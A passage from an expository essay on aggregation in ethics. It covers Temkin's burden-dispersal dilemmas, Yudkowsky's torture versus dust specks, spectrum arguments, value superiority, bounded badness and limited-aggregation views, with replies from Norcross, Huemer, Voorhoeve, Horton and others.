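|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| P2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| P3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| P4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| P5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| P6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| P7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| P8 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| P9 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| P10 | 10 | 2 | 11 |

Anonymity implies that B and its rearrangement are equally good. Everyone is one unit better off in the rearrangement than in A, so the rearrangement is better than A by the Pareto principle. B must therefore also be better than A, but the Disperse Additional Burdens View favours A. The same rearrangement works in the larger version, in which one person out of a thousand loses 998 units, so the conflict doesn't depend on the small numbers.

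A supporter of Temkin might reject Anonymity because it ignores what happens to the person who drops from 10 to 2, whereas Temkin's principle depends on how much each person loses compared with the alternative. This doesn't help much, because repeating the change produces the same difficulty without Anonymity. Suppose P10 loses 8 while the others each gain 2, then P9 loses 8 while the others gain 2, and so on until everyone has lost 8 once. Each person has also gained 2 nine times, so everyone ends up 10 units better off. Refusing every change because of the large loss to one person would deprive everyone of those 10 units.

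Clark and Pummer also argue that Temkin's dilemmas cannot arise on the Internal Aspects View, on which an outcome's value depends only on its own features. Their proof assumes that a group can produce only finitely many outcomes, each with its own degree of goodness:

1. At least one of these outcomes is no worse than any other. Call it O, and suppose that the group produces it.
2. Suppose that one member could have produced something better by acting differently while the others did the same. Call that outcome O+.
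3. O+ is also an outcome that the group could have produced together, and on the Internal Aspects View it is better than O for the group as well as for the individual.
4. But O was no worse than anything the group could produce, so O+ cannot exist.

So there is always at least one way for everyone to do the best they can individually without producing a worse outcome collectively, though people can fail to find it. Clark and Pummer give an example in which two people achieve 10 if both act, 0 if neither does, and −10 if only one does. If neither acts, each has done the best possible given what the other did, but they could achieve 10 by coordinating. Coordination would not help in Temkin's reservoir case, because each rescuer does best by diving straight in, whatever the others do.

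The proof requires degrees of goodness to have a transitive order, and it is sound with that assumption. Muñoz points out that the Internal Aspects View does not guarantee such an order by itself. The proof shows how much Temkin's dilemma depends on rejecting the Internal Aspects View, but it does not refute him, since he already rejects that view. Clark and Pummer also suggest that people's reaction to Uhuru may come from ideas about how to act in an emergency rather than from a view about outcomes.

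### Is every step as bad as the series?

In comments on Chappell's post, the philosopher Douglas Portmore questions whether the repeated case tells us anything about a single choice. It would be wrong to give somebody fifty doses of Tylenol in fifty minutes, but that does not make it wrong to give one. He also mentions Warren Quinn's self-torturer. *The Self-Torturer (Quinn)*, a set of lecture notes, describes a person who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and receives $10,000 each time she turns it up by one. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the last one is agony, and $10 million would not make up for it. She shouldn't go all the way to 1,000, but it doesn't follow that she shouldn't go to 1.

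Chappell agrees that a bad series of choices can include harmless ones, but he thinks Parfit's case is different because its choices are independent. The effect of a Tylenol depends on whether the patient has already taken one. But the value of saving Bob from a year of pain, at the cost of a minute for each of a million others, does not depend on whether someone has done the same for Jim. So if all the choices are alike and the whole series is bad, each choice must be bad, even when someone faces it only once. He says the same of the self-torturer if every step adds the same amount of pain and the same benefit. But if extra money matters less the more she has, the early steps may be worth taking and the later ones not.

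Portmore, who favours aggregation, accepts that each choice has the same consequences however often people repeat it. But he thinks the moral status of a choice might depend on the number of repetitions, for instance because people could reasonably reject a principle that permits a million such choices. Chappell replies that he is more interested in which harms are worse than in what people may do. Temkin's principle is about outcomes, so Chappell's question is the relevant one.

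Independence is open to doubt even for outcomes. Huemer's days of pain are equally unpleasant, but they need not have equal effects on a life. One day hardly matters in a life otherwise free of pain. It might matter more to someone who has already lost three years, in which case her extra day might not be "relatively small". This would affect the series from the first dispersal, where 999 of the 1,009 people who get an extra day already face 1,000 days. The last dispersal is much easier to accept, because it takes one person from 1,999 days to 1,000 and everybody else from 999 to 1,000.

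Suppose the badness of a person's pain grows with the square of the number of days it lasts. The first 505 dispersals then make things worse overall, and the remaining 495 make them better, but not by enough to compensate. But if only one person faced 1,000 days of pain and nobody else had any, spreading the burden would reduce the total badness from 1,000,000 to 1,010. So Portmore could be right that a single dispersal is good even though a thousand are bad, without conflicting with transitivity or the Pareto principle.

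This solution helps Temkin less than it seems to. If we measure burdens by how bad they are for people, the dispersed burden in the single case is smaller, so a total utilitarian would spread it too. In Clark and Pummer's version of the reservoir, the dispersed burden is larger even on that measure. Temkin could instead limit the principle to people who do not already bear much, but its wording concerns only the additional burden, and one day is a tiny part of a life whether or not other painful days came before it. With such a limit, Uhuru would need to know how many batteries were already in the reservoir to tell which outcome was better.

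## Torture or dust specks: the rival answers

In October 2007, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a blog post that asks readers to choose between one person being tortured for fifty years and 3^^^3 people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. The speck is barely noticeable and irritates the eye for a fraction of a second before the person blinks it away. Readers are to assume that it causes no indirect harm, such as car crashes.

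In computer scientist Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, 3^^3 is an exponent tower of three 3s, or 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of that many 3s. A tower of only four 3s gives a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

Yudkowsky wanted a number of specks so large that nobody would need to calculate anything. A reader's reply, *How bad is the torture option?*, does attempt a calculation. It assumes that a person has ten perceptions a second and that a moment of torture is about 500,000 times as bad as a speck. On those assumptions, fifty years of torture is as bad as roughly eight quadrillion specks, which is far fewer than Yudkowsky's number.

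Norcross (1997) had defended a similar claim about headaches ten years earlier in *Comparing Harms*. He argues that enough minor, hour-long headaches would be worse than one premature death. If so, consequentialists must accept that killing an innocent person would be permissible if nothing else could stop the headaches. Many people balk at this, but Norcross points out that raising a speed limit can seem reasonable, even though it makes life only slightly more convenient for many people and leads to a few deaths.

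The Disperse Additional Burdens View supports choosing the specks. A speck is a negligible part of a life, fifty years of torture is most of a life, and the number of people who would get specks, 3^^^3, is "vastly larger" than the one person who would be tortured. But the view holds only "in general", so someone could apply it to a trillion specks and abandon it at 3^^^3. People who choose the torture can therefore still agree with Temkin about the aid group and the farming equipment. Anyone who prefers the specks whatever their number needs the stronger Second Standard View.

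### A chain from torture to specks

Temkin uses spectrum arguments to question transitivity. People who choose the torture keep transitivity and accept its conclusion, that enough dust specks are worse than the torture. Fifty years of torture for one person seems less bad than 49 years for each of a million people, which seems less bad than 48 years for each of 10¹⁸. Each step multiplies the number of people by 1,000 and then squares the result, so the next group has 10⁴² people, who suffer for 47 years each. The numbers grow this fast to allow for the idea that each extra victim matters a little less than the last.

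Once the torture is down to a few minutes, the chain can continue through broken legs, grazed knees and stubbed toes to specks of dust. Even if this takes a million steps, the last group contains fewer people than a power tower of just five 3s. If every step makes things worse, transitivity implies that 3^^^3 specks are worse than the torture.

*Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) reduces the argument to two premises, transitivity and Replacement. Replacement is the claim that things get worse if suffering becomes slightly less intense but affects 100,000 times as many people. For example, it would be worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees than for one person to be in water at 200 degrees, and worse still for 10,000 people to be in water at 199.98 degrees. Repeating this step eventually leads to a huge number of people in water that is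 only mildly uncomfortable.

Some readers objected that nobody can measure suffering on a numerical scale. The argument doesn't need such a scale, because the water's temperature can be measured even if the pain can't. But the argument does need Replacement to be true at every step, so anyone who prefers the specks and accepts transitivity has to say where Replacement fails.

### Tiny risks of torture

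People accept small risks of terrible harm for modest benefits all the time. *Defending One Dimensional Ethics*, a dialogue about utilitarian reasoning, notes that driving a few miles carries more than a one in 100 million chance of death, yet people happily drive farther than that to get to the beach.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, quotes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's argument for choosing the torture. Suppose that everyone in a population of 3^^^3 can either get a speck for certain or enter a lottery in which one person will be tortured. For each person, a one in 3^^^3 chance of torture seems better than a certain speck. The lottery is therefore a better prospect for everyone, so it seems right to choose it, even though one person is certain to be tortured.

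Norcross (1998) reaches a similar conclusion in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, without such enormous numbers. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since those risks would kill five people on average. It also seems better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. By transitivity, one death is better than five million moderate day-long headaches.

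A defender of the specks could reply that a good prospect for everyone is no comfort to the person who loses the lottery. We could judge outcomes by what actually happens to people, and with the specks nothing serious happens to anybody. But then an outcome can be better even though everyone would have had reason to reject it in advance, when they knew only their own chances.

Ibrahim Dagher, who prefers the specks, instead denies that he would accept a tiny risk of torture to avoid a slightly worse speck. Bentham's Bulldog answers that even scratching an itchy nose would then be a mistake if it raised the chance of torture by one in a googolplex. One reader replies that equally small chances of great joy might cancel out such risks. But they would have to cancel exactly, because any remaining risk of torture would still make scratching a mistake.

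Bentham's Bulldog also adapts an argument from Huemer that doesn't rely on anyone's preferences about their own risks. Let N be an enormous number, and suppose that in each of N galaxies there is a choice between sparing everyone on a planet a stubbed toe and taking a one in N chance of sparing one person torture. Sparing the toes seems better in any one galaxy, and events in distant galaxies shouldn't affect this. If sparing the toes is better in each galaxy, it seems better in all of them together. Across all N galaxies, the alternative would spare one person torture on average, so enough stubbed toes must be worse than one torture.

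This argument assumes that combining better parts makes a better whole. Supporters of the Essentially Comparative View already have to deny this to resist Huemer's argument about odd- and even-numbered pains. Those who keep transitivity have less reason to deny it. Parfit's argument about repeated choices also applies to the specks. If all 3^^^3 people faced torture and somebody replaced each person's torture with one speck for everyone else, everyone would end up with almost 3^^^3 specks.

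### Feelings about large numbers

Huemer thinks people often judge how bad an outcome is by how much aversion they feel when they think about it. This works poorly for large numbers, because aversion grows more slowly than the harm and people can feel only so much of it. Imagining a billion years of pain does not feel a thousand times as bad as imagining a million. People would therefore tend to underrate an enormous number of specks even if together they were much worse than the torture.

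In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky (2008) cites research on how poorly people respond to quantity. People would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In an Israeli study, people gave far more to help one sick child than to help a group of eight, although the treatment cost the same. These results are only indirect evidence about the specks, since donations also depend on what people can afford and whom they feel close to.

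Norcross has a similar worry about Temkin's comparison of torture with minor pain in a single life. In one version, the life with the minor pain would last about 32 million years. Two years of torture in a life that long is proportionally equal to 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. Norcross suspects that people picture two years out of an ordinary life, and so overestimate how much the torture matters.

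These points are a good reason to distrust a gut reaction to 3^^^3 specks. But a person can prefer the specks without imagining the number, because she may think that a speck makes no difference to anybody's life, whether ten people get one or 3^^^3 do. The chain also depends on judgements about unimaginable numbers, since nobody can picture 10¹⁸ people any better than 10⁴².

### Nobody suffers the sum

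In the torture case, one person suffers agony for fifty years, while the specks make no one's life noticeably worse. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog wrote that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion separate events that "never 'meet'" to form one great pain. No one experiences the large total that comes from adding them up.

This is true, but it can't be the whole case for the specks. No one person suffers a million broken legs either, but a million are clearly worse than one. If harms to different people never added up, a million tortures would be no worse than one. John Taurek argued that numbers do not count in choices about whom to save, but few philosophers agree with him, and Parfit (1978) criticises his view in *Innumerate Ethics*. Most defenders of the specks need to explain why broken legs add up but specks either don't, or don't add up to anything as bad as torture.

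Temkin's concern for whole lives offers an explanation. A broken leg is a serious setback for the person who has it, and a million broken legs are a million such setbacks, but a speck does not set back anyone's life. Many harms fall between the two, though, and it is hard to say which is the mildest that counts as a setback to a life.

Another reader suggested a biological boundary between specks and torture, since a speck activates nerve fibres for light touch, while torture activates fibres for pain and the brain circuits behind agony. But a stubbed toe activates pain fibres too, so this boundary would only separate specks from stubbed toes. It would not show that torture is worse than any number of stubbed toes.

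Another reader pointed out that almost anyone would accept a speck to save a stranger from torture, so all 3^^^3 people might agree to the specks. But if they thought only about their own prospects, they might all agree to the torture lottery. Unanimous consent therefore supports either answer, depending on whether people are generous or prudent. Generosity does not settle the question, because people can willingly accept an outcome that is worse overall.

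### Harms that no number of smaller harms can match

Someone who prefers the specks and accepts transitivity can reject a link in the chain by appealing to value superiority, the idea that enough instances of one harm are worse than any number of instances of some lesser harm. In the strong form a single instance is enough, while the weak form requires more, perhaps a million.

If torture is strongly superior in this sense to specks, and all the harms in the chain are comparable, at least one harm must be weakly superior to the next harm down. Otherwise, for any number of people suffering one harm, some number suffering the next would be at least as bad. By transitivity, enough specks would then be at least as bad as the torture.

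Norcross thinks death is the most likely place for a break. But if one death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes, it is worse for one person to die than for every other sentient being in the universe to suffer severe mutilation. He finds this very hard to believe, and thinks a break at a less serious harm is even less plausible.

One reader of Bentham's Bulldog proposed a break at the point where pain becomes unbearable, meaning that the sufferer would do anything to stop it. This is more appealing than a break at an arbitrary number of degrees, since losing control seems important. Bentham's Bulldog objects that something trivial, such as the colour of the light in the room, might affect whether a pain is bearable. Changing the light could then matter more than sparing a googolplex of people a pain that was only just bearable, which is hard to believe.

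Duration raises a further problem. Suppose that ten minutes of some pain for one person is worse than ten minutes of a slightly milder pain for any number of people. If we shorten the more intense pain by one second and give it to 100,000 times as many people, the result seems worse. After 599 such steps, 10²⁹⁹⁵ people have one second of that pain each. Replacing each of those seconds with ten minutes of the slightly milder pain also seems worse. Anyone who accepts the supposition therefore has to reject at least one of these judgments, either about this last exchange or about one of the one-second cuts.

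Supporters of superiority can avoid a sudden jump in badness. In graphs by Aaron Bergman that Bentham's Bulldog reproduces, badness rises smoothly and without limit as pain approaches the threshold. Even so, a pain just below the threshold is only finitely bad and a pain just above it is not, so no number of the milder pains could be as bad as one of the more intense pains. Weak superiority makes the break less abrupt, because one torture could still be less bad than many slightly milder ones. But whether replacing one torture with many milder ones makes things worse would then depend on how many other tortures were happening, perhaps in another galaxy.

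Yudkowsky's more practical objection is that if serious harms had absolute priority, some tiny chance of a serious harm would settle every decision, and lesser harms would never matter. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with the same point about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. If the law against harming humans had strict priority, the robots' other laws would never affect what they did.

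### A limit on how much specks can add up to

Dagher instead puts a limit on how bad any number of small harms can be. Suppose the first speck counts for 1, the second for ½, the third for ¼, and so on. The badness of *n* specks is then 2 × (1 − (½)ⁿ), which never reaches 2. If the torture counts for more than 2, no number of specks can be as bad. Dagher still gives the additive view a probability of about 0.4.

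On this approach, a link fails when one group's suffering is worse than the next, milder harm could ever be, however many people suffered it. Suppose the badness of week-long tortures can never add up to more than 8, but that of month-long tortures can add up to 10. If enough people suffer for a month to bring the total to 9, no number of people suffering for a week could be worse. Whether a link fails therefore depends on how many people suffer as well as how much each suffers.

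Huemer raises several objections to limits of this kind, which he states in terms of well-being. Suppose the value of all well-being has a single limit, and equality has separate value. In a huge population where everyone has the same low level of well-being, its total value is already close to the limit. Making most people better off and nobody worse off would add almost nothing to that value, but equality would be lost. The change would therefore make the outcome worse, contrary to the Pareto principle.

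Setting separate limits on the total badness from different levels of well-being, or from different kinds of harm, creates another problem. Suppose countless people are all in agony, so the badness from agony is close to its limit. If half of them had headaches instead, the other half would still bring the badness from agony close to its limit, and the headaches would add more. The outcome would therefore count as worse, although half the people would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

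Huemer also thinks it absurd that the value of having a child should depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how well they lived. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about suffering, arguing that on such a view, enough torture in distant galaxies would make another person's torture on Earth matter less than the first dust speck in an otherwise painless universe.

A view can avoid that result by limiting only the total badness of small harms and letting the badness of tortures add up indefinitely. But then the mildest harm without a limit is weakly superior to the next mildest, because enough instances of it will exceed any limit on the lesser harm. The view therefore faces the same difficulty about where the break comes.

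### A rule about whom to help

Limited aggregation lets smaller claims together outweigh a larger one only when they are close enough to it in strength. According to Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, the view is motivated by the fact that many people would save a large enough group from paralysis rather than one person from death, but would not let anyone die to prevent any number of migraines.

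Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out the rule as follows before criticising it. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

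A claim to avoid a speck is irrelevant next to a claim to avoid fifty years of torture, so the rule favours saving the torture victim, however many specks this causes. Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) bases the test of relevance on sympathy. We can sympathise with someone who wants to escape paralysis even if another person will die as a result, but not with someone who would let a stranger be tortured to avoid a speck. Mann (2026) defends this general approach in a doctoral thesis.

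This is a rule about action, so it doesn't directly answer Temkin's question about which outcome is better. *Aggregation with Constraints* (2020) describes the central idea as being that very strong individual claims sometimes stand in the way of the best outcome. It also notes that Voorhoeve accepts that his rule can have costs "in terms of impersonal goodness". Someone could therefore follow the rule and save the torture victim while believing that the specks are the worse outcome.

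The rule is consistent with every link in the chain. If the only choice is between sparing one person fifty years of torture and sparing a million people 49 years each, it favours the million, and it likewise favours the larger group at each later link. But in a choice between the first person and the people with specks, it favours the first person. This means that "ought to be chosen over" is not transitive, although "better than" can be. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that this cyclic pattern of choice creates two problems for Voorhoeve's theory that Voorhoeve doesn't solve.

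If we could help any group in the chain, but only one, the rule would still determine which to help. The strongest claim would be the one against fifty years of torture, so only claims close to it in strength would count, and we should help the largest group with such claims. The drawback is that adding or removing a group can change which of the other groups we should help.

Horton has another objection, which he calls a "fatal dilemma". To illustrate it, suppose broken legs are relevant to paralysis but not to death, and paralysis is relevant to death. Suppose also that a million broken legs outweigh a thousand cases of paralysis, which in turn outweigh one death.

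On one version of limited aggregation, equal claims on opposite sides cancel out before we decide which others are relevant. On this view, we should save one person from death rather than prevent a million broken legs, and prevent a thousand cases of paralysis rather than one death. If we combine these choices, the two groups we chose to help contain one death and a thousand cases of paralysis, and the other two contain a million broken legs and one death. The deaths cancel, and the broken legs then outweigh the paralysis, so we should help the two groups that we would have rejected in the separate choices.

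We can avoid this by letting the deaths determine which harms are relevant even when there is one on each side. But suppose we start again with a million broken legs against a thousand cases of paralysis, where the broken legs win, and then add two deaths to their side and one to the other. The broken legs no longer count, because the opposing side now includes a death. That leaves two deaths against one death and a thousand cases of paralysis, so the side with the paralysis wins, even though we added more deaths to the other side.

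Hart (2024) agrees that this second result would be devastating, but thinks a good version of limited aggregation can avoid it. He considers the first result unavoidable but not devastating. Supporters who accept his answer must allow that two choices can each be right on their own but wrong when combined, much as Temkin's supporters approve of every dispersal but not of the whole series.
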